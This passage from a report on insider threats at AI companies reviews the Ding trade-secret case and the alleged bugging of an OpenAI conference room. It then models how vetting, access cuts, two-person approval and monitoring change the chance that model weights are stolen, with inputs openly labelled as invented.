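| 2023 | He founds his own AI company in China, Zhisuan |
| December 2023 | He downloads the files to his own computer, less than two weeks before leaving Google |
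| March 2024 | US authorities indict and arrest him |

Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* dates Rongshu's job offer to several months after the copying began, though talks could have started before the offer. The first upload came before any known discussion of the job, so the public chronology does not establish that Rongshu led a loyal employee to steal. He may have started copying with some other plan in mind.

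When Google hired him in 2019, a background check could have examined his degrees and previous jobs, but none of these events had happened yet, and he had no ties to Rongshu or Zhisuan. Even a perfect investigation would have found no warning signs, unless he already had a plan that has never come to light.

A later check would have had a better chance of catching Ding, though not a good one. The uploads continued for 346 days, so a company that screened staff every six months, as RAND recommends at SL3, would have screened him at least once while he was copying. But a US credit report or criminal-record search would not normally reveal talks with a Chinese start-up. A question about outside work would have been much more relevant, but prosecutors said Ding never disclosed his connection with either company to Google. They also said that while he was in China promoting Zhisuan, he made it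 look as though he was working from Google's office. A disclosure rule is still useful against someone who lies, because an employer that learns about the undisclosed job from somebody else can suspend the person's access on that basis, without first proving theft.

Limits on the volume of data would not have helped much either. Prosecutors counted more than 500 files in the first indictment and more than 1,000 in a later one. If Ding spread 1,000 uploads evenly over the period, he moved about three files a day. If the files averaged 1 MB, they came to about 1 GB, the amount RAND suggested a single researcher might be allowed to take from a weights server each month. Designs for chips and data centres can be valuable even when the files are small, as can the research secrets that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues discuss.

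Restricting where files could go would have been a better defense against this theft. Engineers rarely have a good reason to move even one confidential design file to a personal account. Ding's account was on Google's own cloud service, so the rule would have had to distinguish company storage from employees' private storage there. If Google had also required a second person to approve exceptions, Ding would have had to justify the first file or find an accomplice.

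No control stopped Ding. He stayed at Google for at least seven months after the last upload, and he downloaded the collection about 19 months after the first upload. Google could have examined its records at any time in that period, but an investigation after May 2023 would have been too late to prevent the copying. The trial concerned what Ding took and what he intended, so it gives other employers a detailed example of a theft but little information about what Google changed afterwards or whether those changes work.

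### What the courts decided about Ding

The first indictment charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*. By trial, he faced fourteen counts, half of them for economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. A jury convicted him on all fourteen in January 2026. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026).

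On 20 August, less than seven months after the verdict, federal judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's espionage convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, while copying the files, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Prosecutors had pointed to Ding's application to a Chinese government talent programme, but he applied in late 2023, months after the uploads ended. The seven theft convictions still stand.

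Anyone who cites the January verdict without the August ruling overstates what the courts have found. Gekker and colleagues used the case to argue for deeper vetting against agents of foreign states. After the August ruling, the case is better evidence of a different danger, an engineer who takes his employer's secrets while building a business elsewhere. In a Zhisuan document, Ding mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and wrote that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". An intelligence agency could check its files for ties between Ding and a foreign spy service and correctly report finding none.

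On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months, which the judge thought did not fully reflect the seriousness of what Ding had done. Ding was also fined $25,000 and ordered to pay more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing. In October the State Department also sanctioned his business network, which consists of five Chinese entities according to Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026).

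Prosecution may still discourage other engineers, especially those who want to keep working in the United States. But a sentence of under a year is a modest deterrent for someone who hopes to found an AI company with what he steals. Sanctions can make stolen secrets less profitable for the companies that receive them, but people who have learned the designs will still know them.

### The recording device at OpenAI

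On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a small audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The company concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier. Staff found it during a routine check, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which relays Financial Times reporting.

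OpenAI said it used its own AI models to understand the device and to identify the employee who had planted it. Its cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates, but the room had no camera. OpenAI installed one, which allegedly recorded him checking behind the television in early October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man* (2026). On 5 October, security staff found a bag that contained his wallet, his identity card and a second recording device, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026). Federal agents arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day.

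A hiring check in 2025 would have shown that Alfozan was an accomplished engineer who had studied at MIT and Berkeley, worked at Meta for five years and been a permanent US resident since 2020. He did not conceal his ties to Saudi Arabia. The Los Angeles Times reports that he is listed as a partner at a venture capital firm in Riyadh and has spoken on a podcast about building expertise in the United States before returning home. If he already held the Riyadh post when OpenAI hired him, the company could have asked about conflicts of interest. But many engineers working abroad invest at home and hope to go back, so such ties would be a poor reason to reject an applicant. His lawyer has urged people not to make assumptions about him because he is Saudi.

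The suspicion has a precedent in Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee who was convicted in 2022 of spying for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said he had passed on private information associated with the kingdom's critics in exchange for hundreds of thousands of dollars. His case makes it reasonable for AI companies to plan for recruitment by the Saudi government, but it is not evidence against Alfozan.

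Prosecutors emphasise contacts he had long after he was hired. They say that in August and September 2026 he was in touch with Saudi officials, including the communications minister, and repeatedly asked one of OpenAI's AI tools about the company's meetings with Saudi organisations. NDTV also reports that a member of the Saudi royal family he regularly communicated with wanted to hire him for an AI company starting up in the kingdom.

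Periodic screening might have missed all of this. On the SL5 Task Force's schedule, a company that hired someone in July 2025 would rescreen them in August 2026 if the job were at the highest level of sensitivity, and in January 2027 if it were at the lowest. Alfozan worked on the product team, so his rescreening would probably have fallen closer to the later date. His questions to the AI tool could have given an earlier warning. But he also hosted a round table that the Saudi minister attended, so he may have had an innocent reason to ask about the minister's visit. An alert would have justified a conversation with his manager but not dismissal.

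OpenAI had already restricted access to the room. Only executives and their assistants could book it, and prosecutors say Alfozan had no authority to enter. If he did plant the device, the restriction failed to keep him out physically. A lock that recorded each entry, a camera or more frequent searches would have addressed that failure, and OpenAI could have introduced all three without assessing his loyalty. Two-person approval would not have helped, because eavesdropping on a conversation involves no transfer for a second person to approve.

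### What prosecutors say they found

In October, OpenAI said it had no indication that the employee had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. In a filing on 23 November, prosecutors said they had found dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI, many of which discussed possible trade secrets, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). They also reported finding a photograph of what appeared to be confidential terms for a partnership with another company, and said the employee seemed to have uploaded at least some of the recordings to cloud storage. Antena 3 reports that the recordings total more than 160 hours and include at least one meeting with representatives of a foreign government.

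If this is correct, OpenAI's detection was less impressive than it first appeared. The company found the device about two days after it was installed, but prosecutors say the recordings span three weeks in September, so most of the eavesdropping would have happened before anyone noticed.

The indictment of 27 October charges Alfozan only with intercepting oral communications, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026). ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段* reports that he pleaded not guilty on 6 November and faces up to five years in prison if convicted. His lawyers stress that prosecutors have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. They deny that he has special or covert ties to the Saudi government and describe him as an overly curious tinkerer.

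The two sides also disagree about his travel plans. Prosecutors pointed to one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for Alfozan, his wife and their newborn son, and said the Saudi government had originally paid for his wife's and son's tickets. After his arrest, a member of the Saudi military rebooked their journey. The defence replied that this man was a relative by marriage, that Alfozan's wife left because of a visa problem and that the family had booked the original trip in advance.

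In the most recent ruling, on 24 November, Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said. A week earlier, prosecutors had told the court they were not aware of any evidence of espionage, trade-secret theft or work as a foreign agent, but at the hearing they said they had certainly found trade-secret material on his computer. That does not show how he got it or what he meant to do with it. His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay. Until then, a company can use the case to consider how spoken secrets might leak, but should not count it as a known case of a state-directed insider.

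### How much OpenAI's employees could see

OpenAI employees could learn a great deal without a hidden microphone. In a Reuters report carried by NDTV, the five people who described the company's widely accessible code repository said OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-sharing service, and on the messaging service Slack. Some former employees said the discovery of the recording device did not surprise them.

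OpenAI says it keeps the weights and much of its most sensitive work outside the shared repository. It also says it has restricted access to sensitive research, and one of the five people confirmed this. The critics are anonymous and partly describe past practice, so their account doesn't show how much an ordinary engineer can see today. But OpenAI's statement that it has restricted access implies that access used to be wider.

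The same permissions can become more dangerous over time. According to the five people, the size and complexity of the shared repository may have deterred some attackers in the past, but AI agents can now sift through that much material. An employee whose permissions have not changed for years could therefore find far more than when a manager first approved them. Access reviews need to consider people's tools as well as the files they can open.

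Wide access also helps outsiders. In July 2026 three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached internal systems that included the shared repository. The employees had done nothing disloyal, so vetting could not have prevented the break-in. If each account had given access only to the code its owner needed, the researchers would have reached less. OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks.

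OpenAI appears to have started tightening its systems before the device was found. In August a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. The company also says it now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools. Three people said it had not done so before. This work competes with research for engineers' time. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". This may explain why a company would rather add a background check, which mostly burdens applicants, than divide up a repository that its engineers use every day.

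### What three detected cases cannot show

These cases came to light because someone noticed them and made them public, so they cannot show how often insiders steal from AI companies. The number of harmful insiders implied by three public cases depends entirely on the share that becomes public:

| Share of harmful insiders who become public (invented) | Harmful insiders implied by three public cases |
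|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 6 |
| 1 in 10 | 30 |
| 1 in 100 | 300 |

In the Wall Street Journal report that Mint carried, Randy Watt, whose consultancy assesses threats for companies, said that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there". If so, companies catch about one in seven thieves. He may be right, but he offered no data, and nobody knows the true share. Even with an accurate count of thieves, calculating the rate of theft would also require the number of people who had similar access and took nothing.

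The three cases may also have been unusually easy to detect. The worker at KnowBe4 loaded malware, Ding left a record of uploads, and whoever bugged OpenAI's conference room left a device behind a television. A researcher who memorises a training method and describes it to a competitor leaves none of these traces. Companies also choose which incidents to disclose. KnowBe4 published an incident in which it lost no data, but another employer might have dismissed the worker and said nothing.

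The cases also cannot show how many insiders were already dangerous when they were hired. One of the three was an impostor from the start, but adding the 300 or more companies affected by North Korean schemes would make impostors the overwhelming majority. That would seem to contradict Martin and Mercer's conclusion that most harmful insiders become active after joining. The conflict may arise mostly because the counts include different kinds of insiders, since an impostor who only collects a salary is a very different threat from an engineer who copies chip designs for a year.

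## A numerical comparison of vetting, access limits and two-person approval

Nobody knows how often insiders try to steal model weights, so no company can calculate its true risk. It can still compare measures by applying each of them to the same invented company. Every input below is an assumption:

- 1,000 people can copy the weights.
- Each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying to steal them in a given year, whatever their colleagues do.
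- Every attempt succeeds unless one of the measures stops it.
- Vetting excludes 20 percent of would-be thieves and deters 10 percent of the rest.
- Access minimisation leaves 50 people who can copy the weights, each as likely to steal as before.
- A second person must approve every copy, and is complicit or deceived 5 percent of the time.

The chance that one person does not try in a given year is 0.9999. The chance that none of the 1,000 tries is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90.5 percent, which leaves about a 9.5 percent chance of at least one theft. For *n* people who each have a chance *p* of stealing the weights, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

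Vetting and two-person approval reduce *p*, and limiting access reduces *n*. After vetting, 80 percent of would-be thieves remain and 90 percent of those still try, so *p* falls to 72 percent of its original value.

| Measures in place | Calculation for one year | Chance of a theft in one year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 − 0.9999^1,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| Vetting | 1 − 0.999928^1,000 | 6.9% | 51% |
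| Access cut to 50 people | 1 − 0.9999^50 | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Two-person approval | 1 − 0.999995^1,000 | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| All three | 1 − 0.9999964^50 | 0.02% | 0.2% |

Vetting alone would have to stop 95 percent of would-be thieves to match the access cut. The other two measures could perform far worse than assumed and still match vetting. An access list of 720 people would be enough, as would an approver who let 72 percent of thefts through.

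The credit for vetting again depends on the order in which the company counts the measures. If vetting is counted first, it lowers the yearly chance of theft by 2.6 percentage points, about 27 percent of the three measures' combined reduction. If it is counted last, it lowers the chance from 0.025 to 0.018 percent, less than a thousandth of the combined reduction. Averaged over all six orders, vetting gets about 10 percent of the credit and the other two measures get about 45 percent each. In every order, vetting removes 28 percent of the remaining risk, as long as the measures fail independently.

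### What evidence there is for the inputs

The closest published estimates of *p* come from research on secrets. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) uses the same expression, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, for the expected number of leaks per year from a group keeping a secret. He estimates *p* from three scandals that insiders exposed: mass surveillance by the NSA, unsound forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee experiment, in which US health officials left men with syphilis untreated. His estimates range from about 4 to 245 leaks per million people per year. The assumed 1 in 10,000, or 100 per million, is within this range.

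These figures are a weak guide to theft, because an employee who exposes an abusive experiment has very different motives from one who sells a model, and Grimes also counts accidental leaks. He describes the estimates as lower bounds, partly because he used the largest plausible number of people who knew each secret, such as all 30,000 staff at the NSA. But he chose only secrets that came out, which makes people look worse at keeping secrets than they are.

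Counts of known spies suggest a lower rate. Herbig's report for the Department of Defense covers 209 people from 1947 to 2015, or about three a year. With roughly 3 million people holding clearances, that is about one known spy per million per year. However, most cleared people have never had access to anything as valuable as a leading AI model.

If 1,000 people have access and no protections are in place, these rates give a yearly chance of theft between 0.1 and 22 percent. Companies should therefore not quote the 9.5 percent figure as a forecast in their security plans. The comparison between measures depends much less on the rate, because cutting access from 1,000 people to 50 reduces the chance of theft to about a twentieth at any of these rates.

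The other inputs have less evidence behind them. No published study measures what share of would-be thieves vetting excludes or deters. The assumed 20 percent may be too high for a check at hiring. If a fifth of thieves were infiltrators and the rest decided to steal only after being hired, with no earlier sign, a company would have to catch every infiltrator to reach 20 percent. No one has published a failure rate for people who approve copies of model weights either, but a company could measure its own by sending approvers fake requests and counting how many they accept.

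The figure of 50 people is similar to RAND's access limits, which rest on expert judgement. AI companies do not generally publish how many people can copy their weights. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes that they report approximate numbers of employees and contractors at each level of access, mainly to regulators in confidence. They would also report how they control access, how many people their insider programmes flag and how well their defences perform in simulated insider attacks, including some aided by a foreign state. A regulator could then replace some of the assumptions above with real numbers.

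### An access cut that may not happen

In 2013 the NSA was in almost the same position as the invented company when Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as a system administrator for the agency, leaked many of its secrets. The NSA had about 1,000 system administrators, according to HuffPost, and began requiring two people for some of their work. Its director said he was reducing their number by about 90 percent, as The Fiscal Times reported. By the formula, cutting the number of people from 1,000 to 100 would lower the yearly chance of theft from 9.5 to 1.0 percent.

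The US Department of Defense's Office of Inspector General later found that the NSA had introduced two-person access controls at its data centres and machine rooms but had not effectively reduced the number of privileged users, according to Government Executive (2017). Motherboard, a technology news site, reports that the NSA had arbitrarily removed privileged access from some users and let them reapply over the next three months. The NSA could not tell the auditors how many privileged users it had before or after the removals.

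A company could make the same mistake. If it removed 950 people from the list and 400 of them regained access through old permissions or new requests, 450 people could copy the weights and the yearly chance of theft would be 4.4 percent. The company should therefore base any risk reduction it claims on the number of people who can copy the weights today, and it has to be able to count them.

### Better vetting and more false positives

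Vetting might work much better than assumed, or not at all, so the next table varies the share of would-be thieves that it stops by excluding or deterring them. Under the original assumptions, this share is 28 percent.

| Would-be thieves stopped by vetting | Vetting alone, 1,000 people | With access cut to 50 | With access cut and approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.5% | 0.5% | 0.025% |
| 20% | 7.7% | 0.4% | 0.020% |
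| 40% | 5.8% | 0.3% | 0.015% |
| 60% | 3.9% | 0.2% | 0.010% |
| 80% | 2.0% | 0.1% | 0.005% |

Vetting that stops 80 percent of thieves still leaves a yearly risk of 2.0 percent, four times the risk with the access cut and no vetting. With both the access cut and the approval rule in place, improving vetting from 0 to 80 percent lowers the risk by only 0.02 percentage points.

Stricter vetting also flags more harmless people. Background investigations have no known error rates, but the National Research Council's optimistic polygraph example includes two thresholds that match rows of the table, a strict one that catches 80 percent of spies and a lenient one that catches 20 percent.

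| | Suspicious threshold | Friendly threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless people flagged out of 1,000 | 160 | 4 |
| Harmless people flagged out of 50 | 8 | 0.2 |
| Harmless people flagged for each thief | 2,000 | 195 |

The last row assumes that the company tests everyone once a year and that one person in 10,000 is planning a theft that year. Shortening the access list does not improve this ratio, but it makes the false positives easier to handle. A security team could interview 8 people and check their explanations carefully, but would struggle to do that for 160.

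### When a foreign state chooses its targets

The formula treats theft as each employee's independent decision, so giving access to a twentieth as many people cuts the risk to about a twentieth. But a foreign intelligence service would try just as hard after the cut, finding out who still had access and approaching them. Gekker and colleagues report that foreign states are already trying to recruit insiders to get access to American AI technology.

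To model this threat, suppose a service makes five approaches a year to people who can copy the weights, and each approach has a 2 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds in a year is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6 percent, almost the same starting point as before. Suppose also that vetting makes each approach 28 percent less likely to succeed.

| Measures in place | Risk depends on headcount | Five approaches a year |
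|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 9.6% |
| Vetting | 6.9% | 7.0% |
| Access cut to 50 people | 0.5% | 9.6% |
| Two-person approval | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| All three | 0.02% | 0.4% |

The access cut no longer reduces the risk. It could even raise the risk, because a service with fewer people to study could learn more about each of them. If this doubled an approach's chance of success to 4 percent, the yearly risk would rise to 18.5 percent. But the company could teach 50 people to recognise an approach and make it easy for them to report one, which would be much harder with 1,000. A service might also have trouble finding out who is on the list.

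Under this threat, adding vetting to the other two measures lowers the risk by 0.14 percentage points, about twenty times as much as when risk depends on headcount. Vetting still lowers the risk far less than the approval rule does.

The risk also rises with the number of approaches. RAND points out that repeated attempts raise the overall chance of success, and estimates that the leading cyber powers can carry out more than 100 standard operations a year, though these have many targets and most would not involve recruiting anyone. If a company faced 20 approaches a year instead of five, the risk would be 33 percent without any measures and 2 percent with the approval rule.

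A real company faces both self-motivated thieves and recruiters. Among the spies Wood and Wiskoff classified, 22 percent were recruits of a foreign intelligence service. If the same share of the original risk came from recruiters and did not depend on headcount, the access cut would lower the yearly chance of theft from 9.5 to 2.6 percent. That is a much smaller reduction than in the simple example, where the chance fell to 0.5 percent, but still far larger than the reduction from vetting. Vetting would reduce the risk more than the access cut only if more than about 70 percent of the risk came from recruiters. AI companies may face a higher share than the US government did, since counts of caught spies probably miss many recruits, but nobody has measured that share.

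### When the second approver fails

The approval rule does well in both versions of the example because of the assumption that it stops 95 percent of thefts. This depends heavily on how the company runs it. If a thief can choose who approves a request, and can quietly ask someone else after a refusal, the rule becomes much weaker:

- One approver: 5% of thefts get through.
- Up to five approvers: 1 − 0.95^5 = 23%.
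- Up to ten approvers: 1 − 0.95^10 = 40%.

With 1,000 people on the access list, the yearly chance of theft would then rise from 0.5 percent to 2.2 percent with five approvers and 3.9 percent with ten. The company can prevent this by assigning approvers at random and sending every refusal to the security team.

A foreign service could also recruit both people, much as the gang in Belfast coerced both bank managers. If it makes five independent approaches with a 2 percent chance each, the chance that at least two succeed is 0.4 percent. But the first recruit could tell the service which colleague is in debt or angry with the company. If that information raised the next approach's chance of success to 20 percent, the service would recruit both people in about 1.9 percent of years (9.6 percent of 20 percent). Requiring a third person would help less than the formula implies if all three work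 in the same team and know one another's problems.

Capable thieves can also undermine the assumption that vetting and approval fail independently. Suppose 10 of every 100 would-be thieves work for a foreign service and get past the second approver 41 percent of the time, while the other 90 do so only 1 percent of the time. On average, 5 percent get through, as in the original example. Vetting again stops 28 of the 100, but the effect depends on which 28:

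| Thieves stopped by vetting | Thefts that get past the approver | Reduction due to vetting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | – |
| 28 ordinary thieves | 4.7 | 6% |
| 23 ordinary thieves and 5 foreign agents | 2.7 | 46% |

Vetting that catches only ordinary thieves adds little to two-person approval, because the second approver would have stopped nearly all of them. If vetting also catches half of the foreign agents, it prevents nearly half of the thefts that would get past the second approver. A company that already has a good approval rule should therefore judge its vetting less by how many people it rejects than by whether it can find agents whom a colleague would fail to stop. This is a reason to prefer a check against intelligence files to another search of credit records, provided the files contain something about the agents.

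That may be too much to expect of either measure. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* warns that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the risk from insiders, and that foreign agents are particularly hard to catch. It also quotes Anthropic's February 2026 admission that defending against sophisticated insiders "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". A company should test its plan against such insiders using an approval failure rate well above 5 percent.

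### When monitoring is fast enough

The example omits monitoring because its effect depends almost entirely on timing. Suppose software detects 80 percent of attempts to copy the weights, but staff review the alerts the next morning and stop only a quarter of those attempts. Monitoring then prevents 20 percent of thefts, and the yearly chance of theft with 1,000 people falls from 9.5 to 7.7 percent. If the system instead holds every suspicious transfer until someone has reviewed it, the same software prevents 80 percent of thefts and the chance falls to 2.0 percent. Holding transfers helps more than perfecting the software would, since perfect detection with next-morning review would prevent only 25 percent of thefts.

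Output limits give monitoring more time. With the limit RAND suggests for SL4, a thief would need about two years to copy a useful tenth of the weights. If each weekly inspection had a 5 percent chance of detecting the theft, the chance of detecting it at least once in 104 inspections would be 99.5 percent. A thief who could copy everything in a weekend would face only one inspection. However, this calculation assumes that the inspections are independent. If the inspectors never check the route the thief uses, they will miss the theft for all 104 weeks.

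### Where vetting is worth more

A shorter access list allows the company to vet each person on it more thoroughly. Schneier's *Protecting Against Leakers* puts the cost of qualifying someone for a Top Secret clearance at about $4,000. At that rate, vetting 1,000 people would cost $4 million, and vetting 50 would cost $200,000. If the company spent the full $4 million on the 50, it would have $80,000 for each person, enough for interviews with former colleagues, regular conversations about outside pressure and help with financial trouble. Whether this would catch more thieves is unknown, but it would give the company a chance to notice changes in employees after hiring.

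Vetting can also be worth its price when it earns little credit. With the other two measures in place, it lowers the yearly chance of theft by 0.007 percentage points. Gekker and colleagues estimate that model weights could be worth billions of dollars. If a theft cost $1 billion, vetting would save an average of $70,000 a year, or $350,000 over five years, while checking 50 people once would cost $200,000. The saving would be larger if a stolen model could help someone cause a catastrophe, and smaller if vetting drove away good engineers. Schneier warns that two-person control can double personnel costs, so the measure with the most credit may not be the cheapest.

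The strongest case for vetting concerns people who can override the other controls. Suppose 5 of the 50 people on the access list are administrators or executives who can switch off the approval rule. The expected number of thefts per year is then:

- 45 people who need approval: 45 × 0.0001 × 0.05 = 0.000225.
- 5 people who can avoid it: 5 × 0.0001 = 0.0005.

The five people, a tenth of the list, account for 69 percent of the remaining risk. If deep vetting halved the chance that any one person steals the weights, applying it to these five would lower the total risk by 34 percent. Applying it to the other 45 would lower it by 16 percent and require nine times as many investigations.

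Removing the five people's power to override the rule would lower the risk by 66 percent, nearly as much as vetting that caught every thief among them. A company should do this wherever it can, for example by requiring two administrators to change the approval system. A few people will probably still be able to bypass the controls together or in an emergency, and the company has the most reason to vet them deeply.
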